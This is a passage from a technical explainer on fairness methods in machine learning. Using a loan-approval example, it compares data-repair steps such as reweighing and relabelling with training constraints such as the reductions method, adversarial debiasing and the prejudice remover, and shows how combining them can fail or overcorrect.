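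At that point two models are equally good: one approves everyone who passes, with a gap of 0.18, and the other approves only the unprivileged applicants who pass, with a gap of −0.38. Randomly assigning 68% of applications to the first model and 32% to the second gives both groups an expected selection rate of 0.38, but raises expected errors from 200 to about 264 per 1,000 applicants.

If the multipliers grow large enough, the recorded decision no longer has the lower penalty for some rows, and the method changes those rows' labels as well as their weights. With multipliers of ±0.6, for example, the penalty for a privileged applicant with the favourable label is 1.2 for approval and 1 for refusal. The row therefore enters training as a refusal, with a weight of 0.2, the difference between the two penalties.

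The trained classifier can make predictions without the applicant's group, but leaving the group out can make it much less accurate. If the lender's model uses only the credit check, it must ignore the result to make the selection rates exactly equal. The most accurate option is then to refuse everyone, which misclassifies 45% of the applicants in the file.

### Randomised decisions and grid search

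The reductions method produces a randomised classifier, which is a list of models with a probability for each. According to Fairlearn's documentation, repeated predictions for the same data may differ. Two identical loan applicants could get different decisions, and a refused applicant could succeed by applying again. Some lenders will find these inconsistencies hard to defend.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a second version, grid search, which returns a single model. With two groups, the adjustments to the cost of approval must average to zero across the file, so one number determines both. In the loan file, adding 0.2 for one group means subtracting 0.2 for the other. The developer trains a model for each value on a grid and picks the one with the preferred combination of accuracy and disparity. *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* (2021) used a grid of 100 values with logistic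 regression.

Grid search can miss the target when no single model meets it. In the credit-check example, it finds only models with gaps of 0.18, −0.38 and −1. The lender would have to accept the original disparity or a larger one in the other direction. The lender could also get fixed decisions by keeping only the most probable model from the randomised classifier, but here that model has the gap of 0.18, so the whole correction would be lost.

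Grid search has a practical advantage for large models because, as *FIFA* (2022) notes, the randomised version must store every intermediate model to make predictions. But the grid grows quickly with the number of groups. Four groups need a three-dimensional grid for demographic parity and a six-dimensional one for equalised odds. With 20 values per dimension, these grids would require 8,000 and 64 million training runs, respectively.

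### What the reductions method guarantees

On the training data, the randomised classifier exceeds the limit by at most (1 + 2ν) / B, provided that some classifier can meet the limit. With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the excess is at most about 0.01. In the worst case, the proof allows about 2.6 billion rounds for two groups at these settings. Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default, and after each round it recalculates the best mixture of the models trained so far. The proof also assumes that every training run finds the model with the lowest weighted error, which common learners only approximate.

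There is an additional statistical error for new applicants. For demographic parity, this error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training records in each group, so it is largest for small groups. For equalised odds, it depends on the smaller number of records in each group with a given label, such as the 150 unprivileged applicants with the favourable label. The guarantee also requires future applicants to come from the same population as the training records.

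Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Census Income, COMPAS, law school and Dutch census data, with logistic regression and boosted decision trees. On held-out records it matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and a post-processing method, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing gave efficient trade-offs but often left substantial disparity, and relabelling was often less accurate and less fair than some alternative. Grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but performed almost as well as the randomised version on the test data. All the models had the protected attribute as an input, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would work for lenders who must leave it out.

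Agarwal and colleagues note that the reductions method can produce the reweighing weights through grid search, but only under the equalised-odds constraint, although reweighing was meant for demographic parity. In the loan file, the adjustments that reproduce these weights are 0.25 and −0.5 for applicants with the favourable label, and 0.375 and −0.214 for the others.

### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two models at once, a predictor and an adversary. In the version from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the predictor estimates the label from the features, and its loss L_P measures how wrong the estimates are. The adversary estimates the group from the predictor's output, with a loss L_A. The adversary learns to reduce L_A, while the predictor learns to reduce L_P and increase L_A.

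The adversary's inputs and training data determine which fairness criterion is enforced. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's output. For equalised odds, it also receives the true label, so group differences in the output that the label explains do not help it predict the group. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people with the favourable label.

At each step, the predictor's weights W move in the direction opposite to

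∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to W, proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the predictor has two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 4), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. An ordinary step against (3, 4) would improve the predictions but also help the adversary, because both losses fall when the first weight falls. The projection removes the 3, and the last term puts −0.5 in its place. The predictor then moves against (−0.5, 4), which still reduces its own loss but slightly increases the adversary's.

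If even the best possible adversary can predict the group no better than a guess based on group sizes alone, the predictor's output is independent of the group, so demographic parity holds at every threshold. The convergence proof assumes a shape for the adversary's loss that, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, most neural networks do not satisfy. A weaker adversary gives a weaker guarantee. For example, a linear one can rule out only a linear relationship between output and group.

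In an artificial test, the label depended partly on the group, and the model had the group and a noisy proxy as inputs. Ordinary training gave both inputs weights of about 0.7. After debiasing, the weights were 0.6 for the proxy and −0.6 for the group. The negative weight subtracted the group difference in the proxy, much as separate thresholds for each group would.

On Census Income, Zhang and colleagues used equalised odds, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

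| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.633 | 0.565 |
| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

Neither remaining difference between the sexes was statistically significant. But the true positive rates became equal almost entirely because the model correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men. It correctly identified only two more high-earning women.

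The method is difficult to train. Early versions got stuck in solutions closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, until Zhang and colleagues increased α and reduced the step size during training. They call training "touchy" and warn that poor settings quickly make it diverge. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods, found that adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, with no consistent trade-off between fairness and performance. A developer who uses it should therefore compare several runs, since a single good result may not be repeatable.

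### The prejudice remover

The prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues adds a penalty to the loss of a probabilistic classifier such as logistic regression:

total loss = prediction loss + η × R + a standard penalty on large weights

The penalty R is proportional to the mutual information between the predicted label and the group, which is zero when the two are independent. The developer chooses η, the strength of the penalty, but cannot directly set a maximum gap. On Census Income, ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 85.1% and a gap of 0.189. With η = 15, accuracy fell to 80.1% and the gap to 0.050. With η = 30, accuracy fell to 76.9% and the gap to 0.010. About 76% of the people in that data have low incomes, so the last model is barely more accurate than one that predicts a low income for everyone.

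The penalty is computed from predicted probabilities, so it can be zero even when a lender approves the two groups at different rates. Suppose every privileged applicant has a predicted probability of 0.45, while half the unprivileged applicants have 0.7 and the other half have 0.2. Both groups average 0.45, so the penalty is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves half the unprivileged applicants and none of the privileged ones.

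*Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) showed that this problem also occurs in real data. The paper compared the original penalty with a version that uses the model's final decisions.

| Data set | Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | No penalty | 86.2% | 0.172 |
| Census Income | Penalty on probabilities | 81.4% | 0.056 |
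| Census Income | Penalty on decisions | 82.8% | 0.008 |
| Dutch census | No penalty | 81.9% | 0.171 |
| Dutch census | Penalty on probabilities | 79.0% | 0.161 |
| Dutch census | Penalty on decisions | 71.6% | 0.001 |

Even the 0.056 gap on Census Income is less impressive than it looks, because that model gave the favourable label to only 5% of people, compared with 23.5% in the data. The gap was therefore larger than the overall selection rate. With η above 100, the original method put everyone in one class, which achieves parity trivially. The version based on decisions was more stable, but it has no usable gradient, so it needs a different optimisation method. Both versions can also get stuck in local minima.

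### When the constraint is an approximation

The prejudice remover illustrates a general difficulty. A decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change in the model usually leaves the selection rates unchanged. The gradient is then zero and can't guide training, so many methods use a smoother surrogate instead.

A popular surrogate is the covariance between the group and the signed distance of each applicant's score from the threshold. Suppose nine in ten privileged applicants score 0.1 above the threshold and one in ten scores 0.9 below it, while the unprivileged group is the mirror image. Both groups have an average distance of zero, so the covariance is zero, but the selection rates are 0.9 and 0.1. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg warn in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020) that a model can satisfy a relaxed constraint and still be "surprisingly unfair". According to *Understanding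 Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), points far from the threshold, like the one applicant in ten here, are a particular problem for unbounded surrogates.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) uses a smooth step that stays between 0 and 1. If every applicant's value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the gap between groups' average values is at most ε, the true gap on the training data is at most ε + γ. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, the true gap is at most 0.07. On Census Income and law school data, models trained with an ordinary sigmoid curve missed the requested disparate impact ratio by a wide margin. Making the curve 50 times steeper brought the actual ratio close to the requested one.

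Khatti and colleagues also compared hard limits with penalties. On the law school data, a stronger penalty sometimes increased the disparity, and on both data sets the developer had to search for the penalty strength that gave a particular result. A hard limit avoids that search, though each training run takes slightly more computation. Combining several limits can still reduce accuracy substantially. On Census Income, a model with a minimum disparate impact ratio of 0.8 was 81.4% accurate, and adding a limit on a second fairness measure reduced this to 75.7%.

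### Reliance on the recorded labels

All three methods learn from the recorded labels, even when the fairness criterion ignores them. A demographic parity constraint can counteract bias in the labels, but the prediction loss still moves the model towards that bias. Kamishima and colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper with artificial data in which each person had a fair label, unrelated to the group, and a biased one. They trained only on the biased labels. On new data, ordinary logistic regression matched 98.4% of the biased labels and 89.4% of the fair ones. The original prejudice remover matched fewer of the biased labels (92.8%) but more of the fair ones (92.0%). This result depends on the fair labels having equal rates in both groups, which a lender cannot assume about real applicants.

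Equalised odds offers less protection because the constraint uses the recorded labels. Suppose past loan officers wrongly gave the unfavourable label to 50 creditworthy unprivileged applicants, so the file shows 150 creditworthy members of the group instead of 200. A model with recorded true and false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups meets equalised odds. If it approves the 50 at the same rate as others with the unfavourable label, it approves 120 + 10 = 130 of the 200. The group's real true positive rate is then 0.65, compared with 0.8 for the privileged group if that group's labels are correct. Kamishima and colleagues (2012) call unfair labelling or sampling a "negative legacy" and consider it hard to detect or correct without further information, such as a small set of fairly labelled cases.

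## When using both can help and when one is enough

### The case for two steps

Bias can have more than one source, as in the Census Income test where training widened the gap already present in the labels, but it does not necessarily need more than one remedy. A fairness constraint limits the gap in the model's decisions wherever that gap came from, so a lender could reach its target without repairing the data. Ghai and colleagues, however, argue for combined pipelines because bias can come from the formulation of the problem, the choice of data, the design of the model and its deployment. They compare a series of interventions to public policies that address inequality in education, employment and promotion.

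Another argument is that repair alone does not control the predictions. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, express this as an identity that holds for any model on its training data:

gap in predictions = gap in labels + error bias

A group's net error is the share of its members the model wrongly approves minus the share it wrongly refuses. The error bias is the privileged group's net error minus the unprivileged group's. In the credit-check example, the model wrongly approves 40 of the 500 privileged applicants and wrongly refuses 60, for a net error of −20 / 500 = −0.04. It wrongly approves 70 unprivileged applicants and wrongly refuses 30, for a net error of 0.08. The error bias is therefore −0.12, and adding it to the label gap of 0.30 gives the prediction gap of 0.18 found earlier. Relabelling brings the label gap to zero, but the model still approves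 the same people, so its error bias against the new labels is 0.18 and the prediction gap is unchanged.

Zhang, Wu and Wu tested this on populations simulated from Census Income data, with a true gap of 0.13. Relabelling removed almost all of the gap from the training labels, but a decision tree's predictions still had a gap of 0.06 to 0.07. Randomly flipping some predictions after training reduced it to less than 0.02. This second step was post-processing, not a fairness constraint. The result is good evidence that relabelling alone was not enough, but because the experiment never used the second step on its own, it is no evidence that both were necessary. With the disparate impact remover, a gap of about 0.1 remained even after both steps, and the researchers recommend changing only labels. Their reasoning assumes that new applicants keep their original features, but the remover is designed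 to transform new applicants' features too.

The best argument for repairing data before applying a fairness constraint is that the constraint is measured on that data. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, which depend on the recorded labels and on who is in the dataset. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study datasets with missing people. For example, a lender learns whether someone repays only if it approved them, but it applies its model to every applicant.

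Suppose the privileged and unprivileged groups each have 200 creditworthy applicants, half of them with long credit histories. Past loan officers approved all of them except 80 unprivileged applicants with short histories, so the repayment records cover 200 creditworthy privileged applicants and 120 unprivileged ones. A model that approves only applicants with long histories has a true positive rate of 0.5 in both groups, but in the records the unprivileged group's rate is 100 / 120, or 0.83. An equal opportunity constraint computed from these records would push the model to approve more privileged applicants or fewer unprivileged ones, although the real rates were already equal. Giving each of the 20 recorded unprivileged applicants with short histories a weight of 5 restores the correct rate of 0.5.

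Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants. When they set a separate threshold for each group to equalise the true positive rates in the censored records, the disadvantaged group's threshold was always higher than the one derived from the full population. Weights that corrected for the past screening reduced this problem. They used post-processing, but a training constraint that relied on the same records would have the same error. To calculate the weights, a lender needs some information about the people it refused, such as their application forms.

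### Why a constraint alone can be enough

Under certain conditions, repairing the data first cannot improve accuracy at a given level of fairness. Let x be an applicant's features, a their group, T the repair and g the model trained on the repaired features. The decision is then

f(x, a) = g(T(x, a))

which is still a function of the original features and group. Let F be the set of all such functions, including randomised ones, and let F_T be the set of functions that a model can produce from repaired features. Every member of F_T is also in F, so for any disparity limit ε,

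lowest error in F with disparity ≤ ε is no greater than lowest error in F_T with disparity ≤ ε

The combined pipeline cannot beat the best result from a constraint alone, because it searches a smaller set of models. Repairs that change only weights or labels leave the inputs unchanged and alter the training objective. The resulting model still belongs to F, so it cannot beat the best constrained model either.

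Repair can also make the result worse. In the earlier table of credit scores, full repair gave both groups the same five values, so a model that uses only the repaired score must select equal shares of the two groups, even if the lender would accept a gap of 0.10. A model trained on the original data with a constraint that allows this gap could make fewer errors.

Zeng and colleagues provide further support. Besides their result on changing the proportions of the data, they prove that training with suitable error costs for each group and label also produces the most accurate classifier within a given limit. They tested both methods on simulated data for which they could calculate the best possible accuracy:

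| Limit on the selection-rate gap | Best possible accuracy | Resampling alone | Cost-sensitive training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| 0.10 | 73.6% | 73.5% | 73.6% |
| 0.20 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% |

A second step could have gained at most about half a percentage point. But the simulation was favourable to both methods, because it had 10,000 training records and logistic regression could represent the best classifier.

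The derivation depends on five conditions:

- The labels are sound, so training minimises the real error rate.
- Training can choose among all functions of the features and the group.
- The algorithm finds the best function that meets the limit.
- The file is large enough for its error rates and disparities to match those of future applicants.
- The lender has chosen one fairness metric and one limit.

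### Restricted models and imperfect training

If the lender cannot give its model the applicant's group, training can no longer choose from every function in F. In the credit-check example, the most accurate way for such a model to reach exact parity is to refuse everyone, which causes 450 errors per 1,000 applicants. Suppose the lender first randomly picks 90 of the 280 privileged applicants who passed the check and records them as having failed. Each group now has 190 recorded passes. An ordinary model then approves everyone with a recorded pass, which leaves no gap between the groups and causes about 264 errors.

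This large improvement comes from the group information in the repair. The lender has to apply the same random change to new privileged applicants, so it needs to know each applicant's group. The reductions method also made about 264 errors when its model could use the group. A law against using the group in individual decisions could forbid both approaches.

Repair can also help when the model is too simple. A logistic regression with one weight for the credit score gives each extra point the same weight anywhere on the scale. The disparate impact remover can shift low and high scores by different amounts in each group, so the combined pipeline can represent decisions that the simple model could not. A more flexible model might achieve the same result without repair.

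Repair can also help when the training algorithm is imperfect. If repair reduces the gap beforehand, the algorithm may have less to correct and get closer to the best constrained model. In the credit-check example, grid search finds no model with a small gap, while one ordinary training run on the randomly altered file produces a gap of zero. This gain can be no larger than the original algorithm's shortfall from the best constrained model, so a lender should try a better algorithm or better settings before crediting the repair.

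### Small samples and several goals

When there are few training records, a model can meet a fairness limit on them by luck and miss it on new applicants. Zhang, Wu and Wu derive a bound on this error. For one fixed model and 500 applicants per group, the measured gap is within 0.10 of the true gap with a probability of at least 67%. If the lender chooses between even two models, the bound gives no guarantee. The actual risk is smaller than the bound suggests, but it grows as training searches through more models.

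Reweighing may be more stable because it uses only four counts. But it cannot add information about the unprivileged group, and its weights are unreliable when one count is tiny. With small samples, repair can therefore help or hurt, and the difference is hard to detect. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest disparity that a test could detect in a group of a given size.

Training constraints alone can be enough even when the goal includes several kinds of fairness. The derivation still works if training can impose all the limits together, and Zeng and colleagues derive the best classifier for equalised odds, which combines two limits. Adding data repair becomes more useful when the available software can impose only one limit. The lender might then relabel the data to reduce the gap in selection rates and use a training constraint to equalise true positive rates.

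A model trained with both methods would still face the conflicts between fairness criteria that come from unequal base rates. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that these conflicts also apply to models trained on transformed features. Features can meet several group criteria exactly and still fully separate the outcomes only when the groups have equal base rates.

There is a stronger practical reason for a second step when several models share one repaired file. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that if two tasks have populations with different feature distributions, no single transformation of the data can guarantee demographic parity on both tasks for every non-trivial classifier trained on the result. A lender that repairs one customer file for both mortgages and car loans therefore needs to check each model separately, and may need to constrain each one.

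### Do the labels reflect reality?

The soundness of the labels is the hardest condition to check. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish between the qualities that ought to determine a decision and the records that stand in for them. They call these the construct space and the observed space. For a lender, the construct space would include an applicant's real ability to repay, and the observed space would include credit scores and past decisions. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so a developer has to make an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two worldviews:

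- "What you see is what you get" assumes that differences in the records closely match real differences between people.
- "We're all equal" assumes that the groups have almost the same distribution of real qualities, so a large gap in the records must come from the way the records were made.

A method that treats people with similar records alike will also treat people with similar real qualities alike, as long as the records are accurate. Giving groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination between them if the groups are equal in those qualities. Friedler and colleagues show that each approach can fail under the other assumption. Equalising outcomes between groups that really differ gives some people worse decisions than less qualified members of the other group. When records exaggerate the difference between groups, decisions based on them do too.

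One interpretation of data repair is that it tries to reconstruct the construct space, assuming that the groups are equal. The loan file example shows that its success depends on the true rates. Relabelling promotes 75 unprivileged applicants and demotes 75 privileged ones. The table is based on the assumption that the right people are relabelled wherever possible.

| True favourable rate, privileged | True favourable rate, unprivileged | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after |
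|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 150 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 150 | 150 |

In the first row, the file was accurate, so relabelling adds errors. In the second, past officers were too generous to one group and too strict with the other, and relabelling corrects both mistakes. In the third, their only mistake was being too strict with the unprivileged group. Relabelling fixes 75 labels, leaves 75 wrong and makes 75 correct labels wrong. A lender that believes the groups are equal must therefore also decide what their common rate is.

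Outside evidence can sometimes show whether a recorded difference between groups is real. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example in which two groups reoffend equally often, but one is more likely to be arrested for the same crime. Arrest records would then show a difference in reoffending that doesn't exist. Studies of actual offending could reveal this error, which can't be detected from the arrest records alone. Real differences and biased records can also occur together, in which case neither worldview is correct.

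Some people adopt "we're all equal" as a policy rather than a factual belief. They may accept that the groups differ today but attribute the difference to circumstances outside anyone's control, such as the quality of local schools, and think decisions should disregard it. Relabelling then serves a social goal, but the lender should still expect more errors in predicting repayment. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the important disagreement is about these assumptions, because individual and group measures can each express either worldview.

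### Recovering the best classifier from biased data

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask whether a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate when the training data is biased. They imagine an ideal classifier that approves the same share of each group. The true labels differ from its decisions at random, with the same probability η in both groups, so the true base rates are equal. The disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population, and bias affects only its training records:

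- Each favourable row stays in the file with probability β₊, and each unfavourable row with probability β₋.
- Each remaining favourable row then receives the wrong label with probability ν.

Given unlimited data, training under an equal opportunity constraint recovers the ideal classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first inequality ensures that the ideal classifier makes fewer errors on the biased file than refusing everyone would, and the second ensures that it makes fewer than approving everyone would.

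Suppose the groups are equally large and η = 0.1. Half of the disadvantaged group's favourable rows are missing, and 40% of the rest have the wrong label. Of every 100 disadvantaged applicants whom the ideal classifier would approve, 90 deserve the favourable label and 10 do not. Of those 90, 45 remain in the file, and 18 of these are mislabelled as unfavourable. The file therefore has 27 favourable rows and 28 unfavourable ones (18 mislabelled and 10 correct), so a classifier trained on it without fairness constraints rejects the whole disadvantaged group.

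An equal opportunity constraint prevents this. Refusing all the creditworthy people in one group would mean refusing them all in the other, where the labels are reliable and the refusals would add many errors. The left sides of the inequalities are 0.395 and 0.845, so the constraint recovers the ideal classifier. With much noisier labels (η = 0.4), the first value would be −0.07, and the best model that meets the constraint would refuse everyone.

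The table shows which methods can recover the ideal classifier. Both constraints also require that the labels not be too noisy.

| Method | Missing favourable rows | Wrong labels | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalised odds fails when labels are wrong because correct approvals can be counted as false positives. Suppose both groups in the loan file have a true favourable rate of 0.60, but 150 unprivileged applicants are wrongly labelled unfavourable. A perfect model approves 300 people in each group. Its recorded false positive rate is 0 for the privileged group but 150 / 350, or 0.43, for the unprivileged group, so the constraint rules it out. Reweighting beforehand would not help, because it gives every row with the same group and label the same weight,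 which leaves these rates unchanged.

Reweighting alone works here. Blum and Stangl increase the weight of the disadvantaged group's favourable rows until its favourable rate matches the other group's. In the loan file, each of the group's 150 favourable rows would need a weight of 3.5, so they would count as 525 against 350 unfavourable rows, a favourable rate of 60%. Kamiran and Calders' reweighing formula would instead bring both groups to 45%.

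However, different biases can hide each other. Suppose 100 of 400 disadvantaged applicants are creditworthy, and the other group's favourable rate is also 25%. If half the creditworthy disadvantaged applicants are mislabelled and two-thirds of the uncreditworthy ones are missing, the data for that group contains 50 favourable and 150 unfavourable rows. The favourable rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But with half the creditworthy applicants already mislabelled, any further mislabelling would lead ordinary training to refuse them all. An equal opportunity constraint still recovers the ideal classifier.

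Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity because missing rows distort selection rates. If half the favourable rows are missing, a perfect model that should select half of the disadvantaged group selects only a third of those in the data. But Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive conditions under which demographic parity can also recover the ideal classifier. When wrong labels are the only bias, no rows are missing, and the conditions are the same as for equal opportunity.

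The theorem supports using a single well-chosen step, since an equal opportunity constraint succeeds in every column without any repair. But its assumptions are demanding. One is equal base rates, which in the loan file would mean that the entire 0.30 label gap comes from bias. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to restricted types of model, but only if the best model is fair and would remain the best after small changes to the probabilities. Under their extension, the disadvantaged group can be heavily under-represented, but its favourable and unfavourable rows must go missing at similar rates.

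Blum and Stangl also assume that bias affects creditworthy people at random. Suppose 50 of 200 creditworthy unprivileged applicants have the wrong label. If they are a random sample, a model with a recorded true positive rate of 0.8 approves 40 of them, and its real rate is also 0.8. In the earlier example of biased loan officers, the model approved only 10 of the 50, and the real rate was 0.65. Past officers may have marked down a particular kind of applicant, such as people with short credit histories. Equalising the recorded rates then leaves those people at a disadvantage, and a uniform weight for the whole group does not target them. A lender that knows who was affected can first correct those applicants' labels or weights, then use a constraint to control the model's decisions.

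## How the two steps interact

The second step trains on the file the first step produces and usually measures disparity on that file too. A repair can therefore change the constraint as well as the data. The effect depends on which column the repair alters and which kind of disparity the constraint limits. In the table below, "real" rates are those the lender would find with the original groups, labels and row counts.

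| Repair | Column changed | What a demographic parity constraint measures | What an equalised odds constraint measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights | Real selection rates, but only if it ignores the weights | Real error rates, with or without the weights |
| Relabelling | Labels | Real selection rates | Error rates against the new labels |
| Correlation tuning | Group | Selection rates of the altered groups | Error rates of the altered groups |
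| Disparate impact remover | Features | Real selection rates, if new applicants get the same repair | Real error rates, on the same condition |

### Redundancy

A constraint is redundant if ordinary training on the repaired file already meets it. This happened in the credit-check example when the lender recorded 90 privileged passes as failures. At the exact solution of the constrained problem, every constraint satisfies

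λₖ × (disparityₖ − ε) = 0

A constraint with room to spare therefore has a multiplier of zero. If all the multipliers are zero, the training costs are the ordinary ones, and the reductions method returns the model that repair alone would have produced.

The multipliers can look different while the algorithm is running. An earlier version of Fairlearn's code calculates each one as

λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ))

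Every θ starts at 0 and changes in each round by a multiple of (disparity − ε). With B = 100 and two groups, there are four constraints, and each multiplier starts at 20. At exact parity, all four multipliers shrink slowly at the same rate, so the "too high" and "too low" multipliers cancel within each group. A developer can check whether the constraint is having any effect by looking at the difference between a group's two multipliers.

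A redundant constraint also doesn't reduce a gap that is already within its limit. If repair reduces the gap to 0.08 and the lender allows 0.10, the combined pipeline ends with the same gap of 0.08 as repair alone. To reduce it further, the lender would have to set a limit below 0.08.

Adversarial debiasing does not switch off in the same way, because its projection depends only on the direction of the adversary's gradient, not its length. If repair shrank the adversary's gradient in the earlier two-weight example from (1, 0) to (0.001, 0), the projection would still remove the 3 from the prediction gradient of (3, 4), and the predictor would move against (−0.0005, 4). After a successful repair, adversarial debiasing can therefore keep blocking part of what the predictor would learn, with little gain in fairness.

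### When a constraint only appears redundant

Reweighing left a gap of 0.18 in the credit-check example. A demographic parity constraint should remove this gap, but it won't if the software counts weighted rows when it measures selection rates. The applicants who pass the check then add up to 180 + 55 = 235 weighted rows in each group, so both selection rates are 0.47 and the measured gap is zero. The multipliers cancel, and training leaves the real gap at 0.18.

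This follows from what reweighing does to the base rates. They are 0.60 and 0.30 in the original file and 0.45 for both groups in the weighted one, while the model's true and false positive rates stay the same. If the weighted selection rates are equal, the real gap is

0.15 × [(TPR − FPR) in the privileged group + (TPR − FPR) in the unprivileged group]

Both differences are positive for any model that predicts better than chance in each group, so the real gap cannot be zero. In the credit-check example, the real gap is 0.15 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.18.

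Resampling causes the same problem because copying and dropping rows changes the counts directly. Correlation tuning also causes it, by recording about 136 privileged applicants with the favourable label as unprivileged, about 109 of whom pass the credit check. In the repaired file, roughly 171 of the 364 applicants recorded as privileged pass, as do 299 of the 636 recorded as unprivileged, which is 47% in each group. A lender can avoid the error by training on the repaired file and measuring the constraint on the original one, but this may need custom code if the software accepts only one file.

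### Overcorrection

Reweighing and a demographic parity constraint both raise the threshold for the privileged group and lower it for the unprivileged one. The danger is that someone sets the strength of the second correction without allowing for the first. Take the multipliers of +0.1 and −0.1 from the earlier round of the reductions method and add their effect to the reweighed costs. The ideal learner now approves a privileged applicant when

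1.375 × (1 − q) + 0.2 < 0.75 × q, or q > 0.74

and an unprivileged applicant when

0.786 × (1 − q) − 0.2 < 1.5 × q, or q > 0.26

The result for the two groups depends on how many applicants lie between the old and new thresholds. Suppose the learner can sort the 1,000 applicants into six bands. The counts below match the base rates of 0.60 and 0.30.

| Probability of the favourable label (q) | Privileged applicants | Unprivileged applicants |
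|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 220 |

Each method then produces these decisions:

| Method | Thresholds | Approved, privileged | Approved, unprivileged | Gap | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.50 and 0.50 | 400 | 100 | 0.60 | 270 |
| Multipliers alone | 0.60 and 0.40 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
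| Reweighing alone | 0.65 and 0.34 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| Both | 0.74 and 0.26 | 100 | 280 | −0.36 | 372 |

Either the data repair or the fairness constraint would have been enough to correct the disparity on its own, but using both reverses it and adds 72 errors. The resulting model refuses a loan to a privileged applicant with a 70% chance of repaying and grants one to an unprivileged applicant with a 30% chance.

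An algorithm that solved the constrained problem exactly would correct this overshoot. The overall selection rate is 0.38, so the privileged group is now 0.18 below it and the unprivileged group 0.18 above it. Both deviations break the constraint in the opposite direction, so the algorithm would raise the opposing multipliers until the net multipliers returned to zero. The thresholds would return to 0.65 and 0.34, and the final model would match reweighing alone. If reweighing alone had overshot, the constraint would have corrected that too.

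This safeguard fails if nobody updates the multipliers, for example when a developer tunes them on the original file and reuses them after adding a repair. Grid search can fail in a similar way because it tries only a few fixed values. Suppose the grid for the privileged group's net multiplier contains −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. On the reweighed file, these values give gaps of 0.60, −0.36 and −1, so the lender would choose the model with the gap of −0.36. A grid that included 0 would have found the model with no gap.

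Changing the threshold after training can also undo the constraint's effect. After each fairness step, Nagireddy and colleagues' software selects the threshold with the best balanced accuracy on validation records. Some of their pipelines overcorrected, though the experiments do not establish that the threshold was the cause. In the credit-check example, the constrained model gave privileged applicants who passed the check a 0.68 probability of approval. A single threshold of 0.5 would approve all of them and bring back the gap of 0.18. A threshold of 0.7 would refuse them all, so only unprivileged applicants would be approved and the gap would be −0.38.

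Measuring the constraint on repaired data can also hide an overcorrection. Relabelling can reverse the disparity in true positive rates while the constraint still appears satisfied on the repaired data. For selection rates, using weighted counts instead leaves the original disparity in place.

### Conflicting targets

Suppose the lender relabels 150 applicants to equalise the favourable-label rates, then trains under an equalised odds constraint. A model that predicts every new label correctly meets the constraint perfectly and approves 225 people in each group.

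The model rejects the 75 privileged applicants whom the lender demoted and approves the 75 unprivileged applicants whom the lender promoted. Measured against the original labels, these decisions give true positive rates of 225 / 300 = 0.75 for the privileged group and 150 / 150 = 1.00 for the unprivileged group. The false positive rates are 0 and 75 / 350 = 0.21, respectively, and the accuracy is 0.85.

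The lender could instead keep the original labels for the constraint and use the new ones only for the prediction loss. The two steps would then conflict. Training on the new labels favours equal selection rates, while equalised odds on the original labels requires unequal ones unless the model selects people with and without the favourable label equally often. Suppose an ideal learner can tell exactly which applicants the lender relabelled, and can randomise its decisions. It does best on the new labels, while keeping equal error rates on the original ones, with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.21 in both groups.

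| Labels used by the constraint | True positive rates, original labels | False positive rates, original labels | Gap in selection rates | Accuracy, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
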